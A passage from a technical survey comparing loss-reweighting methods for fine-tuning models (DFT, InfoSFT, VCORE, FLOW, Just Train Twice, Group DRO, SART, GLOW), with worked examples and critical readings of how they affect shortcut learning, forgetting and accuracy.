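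DFT's weights also reinforce themselves, because a token that becomes more likely gets more weight, which makes it more likely still. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that DFT optimises a tighter bound on the RL objective than SFT does, but finds that the model drifts steadily away from its starting point under DFT, and adds a penalty for this drift. *PriFT* (2026) finds that the model drifts less under SFT than under DFT, and recommends computing the weights with a frozen copy of the pretrained model. This breaks the feedback loop, but it also prevents a token's weight from rising as the model learns.

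Liu and colleagues also tested DFT on their arithmetic problems. It did better than SFT when the problems were too hard for the amount of data, but as the data grew, it levelled off earlier and fell behind. This fits the idea that DFT acts like a preference for easier data. However, they trained DFT with a learning rate one fifth of SFT's, which could produce the same pattern even if DFT's weighting had no effect.

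### Weighting the middle

InfoSFT is a compromise between SFT and DFT that gives the most weight to tokens of medium probability. Sabbaghi and colleagues start from the teacher that wrote the training data. If the teacher would write a token with probability p* and the model with probability q, they show that the best update under a limit on how far the model may move is proportional to logit(p*) − logit(q), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Tokens that the teacher finds much more likely than the model does get the strongest push, and tokens on which the two agree get none. Since p* is usually unknown, they replace it with 0.93, roughly the confidence that models have in the tokens of their own correct answers. The weight on a token's loss is then

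$$w(q) = q \times \max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{logit}(0.93) - \mathrm{logit}(q)\bigr)$$

It peaks at a probability of about 0.57 and is zero above 0.93. The next table shows the resulting pull on the correct token's logit. Only the proportions within a column matter, because adjusting the learning rate can offset the overall scale.

| Token probability | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.07 |
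| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 |

Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that this rule beats both SFT and DFT, but the proof assumes that the model never gives a target token more than about 13% probability. In maths, Li and colleagues measured an average probability of 81%, so most tokens exceed that limit.

InfoSFT still did well in practice. After InfoSFT training on the same kind of maths data as in the DFT experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 66.2% on MATH-500 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.8%, both higher than with SFT or DFT. On code, InfoSFT and DFT performed about equally well.

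Plain SFT did better than two reweighting methods, InfoSFT and DFT, when the training targets were unfamiliar to the model. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two epochs on 70,000 long traces from DeepSeek-R1, which open with a special marker that the model almost never writes. On a set of 83 competition problems, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 52.4% with SFT and 47.5% with InfoSFT, but fell to 38.1% with DFT. One epoch of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave 50.9%. On AIME 2024, that combination solved 50% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 43% for two epochs of SFT, a difference of two problems. It might therefore make sense to teach a new format with plain SFT and switch to reweighting once the model has learned it.

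### Weighting by expected benefit

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VCORE*, weight each token by how much training on it should reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. The measure is the inner product of two gradients:

$$s_t = \langle \nabla L,\ \nabla \ell_t \rangle$$

where L is the average loss over the data and ℓₜ is the loss on token t. It is large when learning that token moves the parameters in a direction that also helps elsewhere. The weight is proportional to exp(τsₜ), normalised within each response, and the constant τ controls how sharply it favours the best tokens.

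Gong and colleagues compute the gradient on another batch, move the parameters a tiny step along it, and measure how much each token's loss falls. This needs one extra backward pass per batch, whereas computing a separate gradient for every token would take far too long. They also rescale each update to be no noisier than an unweighted one, because sharp weights otherwise make the loss spike.

Averaged over four models and over tests inside and outside the training domain, VCORE scored 31.0, DFT 30.0 and SFT 29.0. Randomly ignoring 80% of the trace tokens gave 28.8, so most of the tokens in these long traces seem to add little. VCORE did best on in-domain tests for all four models, but DFT did better on out-of-domain tests for the 8B and 32B Qwen3 models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every kind of fine-tuning cut the out-of-domain average from 20.2 to below 10, with VCORE highest at 9.6.

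### Forgetting as a cost of hard examples

Hard examples can also make a model forget skills it already has. Fitting them takes larger changes to the parameters, which can disturb whatever else the parameters encode. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, training on a few very hard problems lowered accuracy on easy ones.

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, propose the reverse of the usual weighting. Their method, FLOW, scores each example once with the pretrained model and gives it the weight

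$$w_i = \exp(-\ell_i / \tau)$$

where ℓᵢ is the example's loss and τ is the median loss over the dataset. An example at the median gets a weight of 0.37, one at half the median 0.61, and one at three times the median 0.05. Methods that guard against the worst case use almost the same formula with a plus sign, and Sanyal and colleagues expect those to cause more forgetting. In their theoretical analysis of a linear model, FLOW nearly stops learning in one direction, which depends on where the old and new tasks disagree.

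The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 395,000 maths problems derived from GSM8K and another benchmark. They then tested the model on MMLU and on MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks, to see how much of its earlier ability it had kept.

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 54.3 | 38.0 |
| SFT | 67.0 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| SFT with an L2 penalty on moving away from the base model | 66.9 | 51.3 | 33.6 |
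| FLOW | 65.6 | 51.9 | 36.0 |

After SFT, the model lost more than half of its programming ability. FLOW preserved nearly all of that ability but scored 1.4 points lower on GSM8K. The penalty preserved almost as much, with a smaller drop on GSM8K. Results for Gemma 2 2B were similar. InfoSFT also reduces forgetting. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on chemistry questions at ten combinations of learning rate and training length, InfoSFT gave a better tradeoff between new and old skills than SFT or DFT.

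### What the weights can express, and what they would do to a shortcut

An example weight applies to a whole response, so it can emphasize problems where a cue fails over ordinary ones, but it can't single out the step where the reasoning happens. A token weight can single out a step, but in DFT and InfoSFT it depends only on that token's probability, which is the same whether the model worked out the answer or guessed it from a cue. VCORE divides a fixed total weight among the tokens in each response, so it doesn't favor one problem over another. A developer could combine example and token weights by multiplying them.

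The experiments in this section measured accuracy, not shortcut use. The logistic example, with 90 ordinary examples and ten exceptions, gives some idea of what to expect. Under SFT, the shortcut stops growing once the model follows the cue with 90% confidence, because the two groups' pulls on it cancel. Under DFT, every example has a factor of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at the same confidence. The net pull on the shortcut is 90 × 0.09 − 10 × 0.09 = 7.2, so it keeps growing. The exceptions supply a tenth of the pull on the reasoning feature under DFT, compared with half under SFT. InfoSFT behaves more like SFT here, and the exceptions stop the shortcut from growing at about 89% confidence.

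FLOW could do more damage if the base model already follows the cue. In the "altogether" problems, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on ordinary problems and 0.05 on exceptions, so the losses on the answer are about 0.05 and 3.0. The median loss is 0.05, and FLOW gives the exceptions a weight of practically zero. Averaging the loss over a long trace would narrow the gap between the two groups, but the exceptions would still get less weight.

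VCORE's measure has a similar bias. At the start of training in the logistic example, the total pull is 40 units on the shortcut and 10 on reasoning. An ordinary example pulls 0.5 on the shortcut and 0.1 on reasoning, so its inner product with the total is 0.5 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 21. An exception pulls −0.5 on the shortcut and 0.1 on reasoning, so its inner product is −0.5 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = −19. Because VCORE compares tokens only within a response, it wouldn't discard the exceptions, but it would favour tokens whose training signal agrees with the cue. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their weights can overemphasise spurious patterns that leak the answer, though they consider this rare.

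### A procedure for choosing

The results so far suggest the following order of decisions for a developer whose aim is accuracy.

1. Check the labels. Inspect a sample of the examples with the highest loss or a pass rate of zero. If many have wrong answers, repair or remove them before giving hard examples more weight. Ren and colleagues found that low-quality data hurt generalisation, and a preference for hard examples concentrates training on the errors. Wrong-answer traces are a partial exception, since some of their steps may be sound.
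2. Measure the average probability that the base model gives the target tokens. If it is close to zero, or the data use a new format, begin with plain SFT. If it is around 0.8, InfoSFT or a threshold on unlikely tokens is worth trying.
3. Sample several answers per question from the base model, and use the pass rate and the amount of data to choose a difficulty from the table below.
4. Test the choice at full scale. The best difficulty rises with the amount of data, so a pilot on a tenth of the examples will tend to favour data that are too easy for the final run.
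5. Test the old skills as well as the new one. If they have declined, add a penalty on moving away from the base model, or give easy examples more weight.

| Base model's pass rate | A few thousand examples | Tens of thousands or more |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero on most questions | Find easier questions or a stronger base model | Start with the easiest questions and add harder ones |
| Mixed | Favour questions that the model usually solves | Favour questions that it solves about half the time or less |
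| Near one on most questions | Look for harder questions | Drop the easiest questions and favour the hardest with reliable labels |

The boundaries in this table are rough because Liu and colleagues measured failure rates with a much stronger model than the ones they trained. They also selected examples instead of weighting them. Strong weighting lowers the effective sample size, so a large dataset may behave like a smaller one and need easier examples.

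A developer who suspects a shortcut needs a criterion other than difficulty, because the examples that contradict the cue may be easy or hard. It is better to weight examples by a dependency score from a model that has learned the cue, and to judge the result on shifted data.

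## Results where the shortcut is known in advance

Weighting examples by what a biased model gets wrong comes from work on text and image classifiers between 2019 and 2021. The researchers either planted the shortcut themselves or labelled the examples where it fails, so they could measure how much a model relied on it.

### Word overlap in language inference

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Developers often train models for this task on MNLI, a set of about 393,000 sentence pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailed" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. Their test, HANS, has 30,000 such pairs, half entailed and half not. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" has the same words as "The lawyer thanked the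 judge" but doesn't entail it. A model that relies on this word overlap gets only the entailed half right.

BERT came close to that pattern. It scored 84% on MNLI, and on the three types of pair in HANS it scored 95% to 99% when the hypothesis was entailed and 4% to 16% when it wasn't. It got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong. The training data explain much of this. MNLI has 2,158 pairs with full word overlap where the hypothesis is entailed and 261 where it isn't, so the cue is right 89% of the time, almost the same rate as in the logistic example. Half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them with a second shortcut and keep the first.

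Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained a biased model on only features of the shared words. They then trained the main model with each example's loss multiplied by 1 − b, where b is the biased model's probability for the correct label. In the logistic example, b is 0.9 for ordinary examples and 0.1 for exceptions, so their weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Each exception therefore gets nine times the weight of an ordinary example, which is the ratio that cancels the shortcut's influence.

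Weighting the training examples raised average accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2% in the repeated runs that Clark and colleagues published with their code. Guessing gives 50%. Individual runs ranged from 58.0% to 66.0% without weights and from 62.5% to 74.5% with them. A smaller recurrent network improved only from 50.6% to 52.9%.

The exact cancellation depends on having two labels. MNLI has three, and Clark and colleagues planted a cue there that reweighting could not remove. They added a token naming a label to each hypothesis, but the token was correct only 3% of the time, so a model could use it to rule out one label. The biased model then gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. The rare examples where the token was correct got about 1.9 times the weight of the rest, but would have needed about 16 times to make the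 token uninformative. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few examples free of the bias.

A developer who doesn't know the cue can't build a biased model from its features. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, instead trained a copy of the main model for several epochs on a small random subset of the data. They reasoned that a model learns surface cues first, and checked this by planting one. They appended a number to 30% of MNLI hypotheses, and in 60% to 90% of those cases the number encoded the correct label. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples where the number was right and almost 0% where it was wrong.

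With weights from this shallow model, HANS accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% reached with a biased model built for the overlap cue. The same method had mixed results in paraphrase detection. On a test where non-paraphrases share most of their words, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) rose from 17.6 to 69.9 for non-paraphrases but fell from 48.7 to 43.7 for true paraphrases. On the ordinary test data, F1 for non-paraphrases fell from 92.9 to 86.7.

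Gains on HANS can also come partly from a general shift towards answering "not entailed". *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) shows this for product of experts, a related technique that combines the predictions of a weak model and the main model during training and drops the weak model afterwards. Accuracy on one type of non-entailed pair rose from 17.8% to 53.5%, while accuracy on the matching entailed pairs fell from 99.4% to 85.6%. The average of the two rose by 11 points, so the model did get better at telling them apart, but the gain on non-entailed pairs alone overstates the improvement.

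HANS has no separate development set, so some researchers chose their settings using the test data. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) did this for the better of its two methods. That method gained 7.4 points, while the other gained 4.4.

### Upweighting a first model's mistakes

Later methods dropped the hand-built model of the cue altogether. Learning from Failure, introduced by Nam and colleagues in 2020, trains two models side by side. The first uses a loss that makes it more biased:

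$$\ell = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where p is the probability of the correct label and q is between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, so the model learns most from examples it already finds likely. As q approaches 1, this becomes the same weighting as in DFT, but here its purpose is to strengthen a shortcut.

The second model weights each example by the first model's loss divided by the sum of both models' losses. Suppose the first model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on an ordinary example and 0.05 on an exception, and the second gives it 0.6 and 0.4. The weights are then 0.09 for the ordinary example and 0.77 for the exception.

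*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model for a limited number of epochs and lists the training examples that model gets wrong. The method then trains a second model from scratch on data that repeat each listed example a fixed number of times. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), by Sagawa and colleagues, needs more information because someone has to label every training example with its group, such as "waterbird on a land background". Training then minimises the highest average loss of any group.

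The table gives accuracy on the worst group, which is usually one where the cue fails. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the type of bird. In CelebA, gender predicts hair colour. In MultiNLI (also called MNLI), negation words predict contradiction, and in CivilComments, mentions of a demographic group predict that a comment is toxic.

| Training | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
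|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closed about three-quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between unweighted training and Group DRO. Average accuracy fell, for instance from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

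Just Train Twice seems to work mainly by changing the proportions of the groups. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the worst group's examples, but these made up only 19% of its mistakes. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified example with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so it mattered little whether the first model had misclassified a particular example.

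Part of the gain also came from balancing the labels. Waterbirds are rare in the training data, so the first model missed many of them even on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Removing these waterbirds from the list of missed examples lowered worst-group accuracy by six points. On CivilComments, balancing the two labels alone did about as well as Group DRO. Label balancing therefore belongs among the controls in tests of any more elaborate weighting.

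Liu and colleagues also tested updating the weights during training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when they made a new list of the model's mistakes every 10 epochs, 72.1% at every 20, 86.8% at every 30, and 88.6% at every 50. This is probably because the exceptions drop off the list once the model gets them right, and the model then starts relying on the cue again. These results are evidence against frequent rescoring, at least when the score is the model's own error.

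The first model must also be trained for the right length of time. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when this model was trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower outside that range. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the method can fail if the first model overfits. A large language model could easily overfit by memorising a small fine-tuning set, leaving few mistakes to upweight. Group DRO has a similar weakness. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) notes that Group DRO can overfit small groups and needs strong regularisation. The paper proposes training the classification layer on a different part of the data from the rest of the network, and reports that this compares well with both Group DRO and Just Train Twice.

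Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice train without group labels but need them to choose settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy on the validation set instead, worst-group accuracy fell sharply.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
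| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

With the wrong criterion, both methods did worse than the unweighted model in the previous table. A small number of labels can be enough, as 119 labelled validation images were for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, but whoever labels them has to know what the shortcut is.

### How SART scores and corrects examples

Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training (SART) applies the same idea to reasoning, using gradients instead of a biased model. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose two signs that an example promotes a shortcut. The first is that its gradient points in a different direction from the gradient on a small validation set that rewards genuine reasoning. They measure agreement, A, as the cosine of the angle between the two, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.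 The second sign is that most of the gradient comes from the answer tokens. They measure this as R, the sum of the answer tokens' gradient lengths divided by the sum for all target tokens.

With the settings Cao and colleagues chose, the score and the weight are

$$S = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\ R - 0.5), \qquad w = e^{-3S}$$

An example keeps a weight of 1 if its agreement (A) is above 0.3 and the share of its gradient on the answer (R) is below 0.5. An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.6 has a score of 0.5 and a weight of 0.22. The method recomputes the validation gradient every five steps, so the weights change as the model learns.

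The second sign is hard to apply to language models. R requires a separate gradient for every token, which is impractical for a trace of a thousand tokens. R also depends heavily on length. If a target has 995 trace tokens and 5 answer tokens, and all their gradients have the same magnitude, R is 0.005, so it would rarely reach the threshold of 0.5.

The logistic example shows when the first sign works. The next table gives the agreement for its ordinary examples and exceptions, with weights based only on agreement.

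| Cue in the validation set | Model | A, ordinary | A, exception | Weight, ordinary | Weight, exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time | Untrained | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Right half the time | Follows the cue with 90% confidence | −0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Right 90% of the time | Untrained | 1.00 | −0.90 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Right 90% of the time | Follows the cue with 90% confidence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

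If the cue fails in the validation set, the score separates the two groups very well, but only after the model has started to follow the cue. If the validation set contains the cue as often as the training set does, the score initially favours the examples that teach the shortcut. Like ADAPT, SART therefore needs a validation set in which the shortcut fails.

Cao and colleagues also change the direction of some gradients, a technique known as gradient surgery. If an example's answer share is above 0.5, they halve the part of its gradient that comes from the answer tokens. If its agreement is below 0.3, they apply a projection:

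$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot g_V}{\lVert g_V \rVert^2}\, g_V$$

where g is the example's gradient and g_V is the validation gradient. This removes everything in g that lies along g_V. When agreement is negative, that is the harmful part. In the second row of the table, the projection turns an ordinary example's pull of 0.1 on the shortcut and 0.02 on reasoning into about 0.01 and 0.04.

But the formula also applies when agreement is between 0 and 0.3, where it removes the component that helps on the validation set. In the first row, the validation gradient points entirely towards the reasoning feature. All 100 examples have an agreement of 0.20, so the projection removes their entire contribution to the reasoning feature and leaves 40 units on the shortcut. Applying the projection only when agreement is negative would avoid this. The problem could affect many examples in practice. Cao and colleagues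 report that examples without the shortcut cluster symmetrically around zero agreement, so about half of them would have weakly positive agreement and lose the helpful component.

Cao and colleagues add a minimax version of the surgery, which looks for the most harmful nearby change to the parameters and then updates the model to withstand it. They say this finds the right strength without tuning thresholds by hand, but they also searched over 80 combinations of settings.

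### What the SART experiments measured

Cao and colleagues built three synthetic tasks, each with 2,000 training, 500 validation and 1,000 test examples. The arithmetic task is to determine whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether a is at least 5. In the financial task, the true rule depends on profit margin and debt, while the shortcut uses revenue. The causal task has a similar design. The next table shows averages over the three tasks. Robustness is accuracy on test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

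| Training | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.8 | 19.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 67.9 | 19.0 |
| Learning from Failure | 69.0 | 19.4 |
| Group DRO | 73.5 | 36.0 |
| Removing examples that the model finds easy | 74.7 | 54.6 |
| Removing examples that influence functions mark as harmful | 76.0 | 47.7 |
| SART, reweighting alone | 75.2 | 40.1 |
| SART, gradient surgery alone | 73.5 | 40.5 |
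| SART, full method | 92.5 | 87.9 |

Robustness directly measures shortcut use, and the full method's lead is very large. Reweighting alone gained 21 points over SFT, less than the 35 points from a much simpler method that deleted every example to which the model gave more than 90% probability after a short warm-up.

These tasks differ from ordinary shortcut-learning tasks because many of the training labels are probably wrong. Cao and colleagues write that 70% of the training data follow the shortcut rule and 30% follow the true rule. If a and b are uniform digits from 0 to 9, the two rules disagree on 25 of the 100 possible pairs, so 17.5% of the arithmetic labels are false. In the financial and causal tasks, if the features are also uniform and independent digits, the rules disagree half the time and 35% of the labels are false.

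The shortcut then correctly predicts 92.5% of the training labels in arithmetic, compared with 82.5% for the true rule. In the other two tasks, the figures are 85% and 65%. In the logistic example, the reasoning feature was always right, and a model could reach a lower loss by using it. Here, following the shortcut fits the training labels best, so SFT's low robustness mostly shows that it learned the labels it received.

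The arithmetic results fit this reading. Each pair of digits would appear about 20 times in training, with roughly 70% of the labels on a disputed pair coming from the shortcut. A model that memorised the majority label for each pair would get only a few percent of the disputed pairs right, and SFT scored 3.2%. A model that always followed the shortcut would be right on 75% of ordinary test examples, and SFT's accuracy was 77.6%. (The paper describes accuracy as covering only examples where the shortcut is right, but a model that followed the shortcut this closely would score nearly 100% on those. The figures probably cover all kinds of example.)

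To outweigh the false labels on the disputed inputs, a method has to give true labels more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the weight of false ones. This takes a score difference of about 0.28 with the weight exp(−3S), compared with 0.85 with exp(−S). This may explain why the strength of the weighting mattered so much in the search over settings, where raising the multiplier from 1 to 3 increased robustness from 44.0% to 74.2%.

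A threshold like this could also explain why the two parts of SART improved robustness by 68.5 points together but by only 20.7 and 21.1 points separately. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to one part correcting the size of each gradient and the other correcting its direction. But if each part alone leaves the false labels slightly ahead on many inputs, combining them could put the correct labels ahead on most of those inputs.

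Just Train Twice scored slightly below SFT, which is surprising given the threshold. If its first model follows the shortcut, that model's mistakes are exactly the disputed examples with true labels, and repeating each of them three times would put the true labels in the majority. The result suggests that its settings were unsuitable, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues show how much those settings matter. If Group DRO's two groups are the examples labelled by each rule, keeping both groups' losses equally low means splitting the probability evenly on disputed inputs, which would explain its 48.0% robustness on arithmetic.

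SART also has access to 500 validation examples whose labels all follow the true rule. In the arithmetic task, 500 random pairs would include nearly all of the 100 possible pairs, with their correct answers, so a model trained on the validation set alone might do very well on the test. None of the eleven baselines trains on this set, so it is unclear how much of SART's advantage comes from its gradient methods rather than the extra clean labels.

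The headline figures are 92.5% accuracy and 87.9% robustness, but the paper's sensitivity analysis, which covers 80 combinations of settings, gives 87.6% and 74.2% for the settings reported as best. Some rows for different settings are identical to the decimal, perhaps because each row gives the best result among all combinations that share one setting. If so, the headline robustness is almost 14 points higher than in the best run of the search. Robustness also varies erratically with the strength of the projection, from 70.2% at 0.5 to 56.4% at 0.8 and 74.2% at 1. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition, but it could be variation between runs, and the tables give no error ranges.

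The score was not especially good at finding shortcut examples either. The full method detected them with an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.85 for reweighting alone and 0.69 for the filter that removes easy examples. If the shortcut examples are the 70% labelled by the shortcut rule, flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.82.

The experiments used a four-layer transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained for 40 epochs. It is thousands of times smaller than most models that developers fine-tune, and it had no pretrained skills. A pretrained model can already add two digits, so it might need only a little evidence to prefer that rule. Singh's *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* uses a setup closer to ordinary SFT. It plants two cues in a sentiment dataset, also studies the word-overlap cue that occurs naturally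 in MNLI, and fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. SART could be tested in the same way.

Pretraining doesn't protect a model from systematically false labels. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems. They multiplied the final answer in the training data by 1.25 whenever a question contained a word such as "percent" or "ratio". After 3,000 steps, accuracy had fallen from 67% to 6% on these questions and from 77% to 68% on the others.

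### Adding counterexamples

Reweighting can't help if the training data contain no exceptions to the cue. Zhang and colleagues built such a case from real chest X-rays. In their 275 training images, every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from the front and every healthy patient from the back. The fine-tuned model reached 97.9% on validation images with the same pattern but 39.6% on test images that broke it. Any positive weights would leave the cue perfectly predictive, so the only way to fix the data is to add examples where the cue fails.

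One experiment tested this remedy on a planted shortcut in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An image classifier was trained on clean pictures, then trained further with a faint square in the corner of every automobile picture. Shortcut sensitivity, measured as how often adding the square to 9,000 pictures of other things changed the prediction, rose from 0.012 before the training with squares to 0.335 after it.

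To repair the model, Zhang and colleagues trained it briefly on a small set of new examples mixed with a larger sample of replayed data. About half of the new examples were correctly labeled pictures of things other than automobiles, with the square added, and the rest were pictures of automobiles without the square. One control used the same pictures and labels but left out the square, and another used random pictures. The table shows how much the repair and each control lowered the shortcut sensitivity.

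| New examples | Counterexamples | Same pictures without the square | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

Adding 50 new counterexamples lowered shortcut sensitivity to about 0.101, and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The matched control lowered sensitivity by 0.087, so more than a third of the reduction would have happened without the counterexamples. Adding more data increased the effect of the counterexamples but not of the controls. The counterexamples beat the matched control in all five random seeds, and the reported p-value of 0.031 is the lowest possible with five seeds.

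The two sets differ only in the square, so this matched comparison is better evidence of a causal effect than most reweighting experiments provide. But the researchers knew exactly which cue to target, and some reliance on it remained even with 200 examples. The study also didn't test reweighting, so it doesn't show which approach works better.

HANS allows a rough comparison between reweighting and adding counterexamples. McCoy and colleagues enlarged MNLI by about 8% with 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% for every type of pair, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Reweighting had raised overall accuracy on HANS to only about 69%. The comparison favours counterexamples, though, because the added pairs had the same sentence patterns as the test pairs.

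McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some patterns from the added data and tested BERT on the withheld patterns. Accuracy on sentences with swapped subject and object rose from 0% to 100%, although no added pair had that pattern. On a separate dataset of comparisons, which also tests word order, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

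Counterexamples can also create a new shortcut. In one of these experiments, none of the passive sentences in the added data entailed their hypothesis. BERT's accuracy on passive sentences that did entail their hypothesis fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned to treat the passive as a sign of non-entailment.

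## Results on language models trained on reasoning traces

Researchers have also tried example weighting when fine-tuning pretrained language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on reasoning traces. These datasets have no labels showing which examples a shortcut fails on, so the studies mostly report accuracy on benchmarks that differ from the training data. A gain can come from the example weights or from a change in the training data, and headline comparisons often combine the two effects.

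### Weighting by how fast the loss falls

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, propose Gain-based Loss Weighting (GLOW), which favours examples whose loss has fallen little since the previous epoch. With ℓ for an example's loss, t for the epoch and σ for the sigmoid function, the gain and the weight are

$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \ell_i^{(t-1)} - \ell_i^{(t)}, \qquad w_i^{(t)} = \alpha\left(1 - \sigma\left(\beta\,\Delta_i^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

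Every weight is 1 in the first epoch. After that, α sets the overall scale and β sets how sharply the weight responds to the gain. Suppose α is 1, β is 12, and two examples both had a loss of 0.60 in the previous epoch. If the first example's loss falls to 0.50, its gain is 0.10 and its weight is 0.23. If the second example's loss falls only to 0.59, its gain is 0.01 and its weight is 0.47, so it counts about twice as much.

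The weight depends on the change in an example's loss, not on its level. An example the model mastered long ago and one it has never begun to learn both have a gain near zero, so both get a weight of about α/2. As training converges, all the weights approach α/2.

Tian and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer questions from the maths dataset OpenMathReasoning and discarded traces longer than 8,192 tokens. They kept about 3,660 traces with wrong answers and an equal number with correct ones, then fine-tuned five models for 20 epochs. The table shows average accuracy on three general-reasoning benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 27 difficult tasks.

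| Model | Before training | Correct traces | Wrong-answer traces | Both | Both, with GLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.06 | 41.50 | 52.39 | 51.69 | 52.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.49 | 51.44 | 66.19 | 65.60 | 67.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.24 | 65.85 | 75.81 | 76.70 | 77.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.60 | 71.31 | 81.17 | 80.62 | 81.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.10 | 36.72 | 51.07 | 51.49 | 53.44 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, GLOW scores 15.81 points higher than training on only correct traces. Adding the wrong-answer traces accounts for 14.16 of those points, and the weights account for the other 1.65. Averaged over the five models, the added traces contribute 11.9 points and the weights 1.1. The gain can't come mainly from the mixture being twice as large as the correct set, because training on the wrong-answer traces alone does about as well.

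The weights give a small but consistent improvement. Across five models and nine benchmarks, GLOW beat the unweighted mixture in 42 of 45 comparisons and tied in two. In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues trained on traces for MMLU questions and tested on maths, where the weights added 3.7 points on average, or 3.0 without AMC, which has only 40 problems. The advantage remained after an identical RL stage, after which Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.5% on MMLU with GLOW and 72.8% without it.

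It is less clear whether GLOW's gains come from picking the right examples. The experiments lack a control that shuffles the weights among the examples. The weights are also not normalised, so the scale of the loss drops to roughly α/2 after the first epoch. Moreover, the weights differ only slightly between correct and wrong traces. In separate runs on the two kinds of MMLU trace, the loss on correct traces fell by at most 0.023 more per epoch than the loss on wrong ones. With β at 12, that difference gives a wrong-answer trace at most about a third more weight than a correct one.

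Tian and colleagues argue that slower learning on wrong-answer traces reflects less shortcut fitting, but they don't test any shortcut. GLOW could temporarily counteract one. As a model learns a cue, the loss falls on examples that fit the cue and rises on the exceptions, so GLOW gives the exceptions more weight. Once the model consistently follows the cue, the loss barely changes on either group, and GLOW gives both similar weight.

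### Whether the wrong-answer traces were wrong

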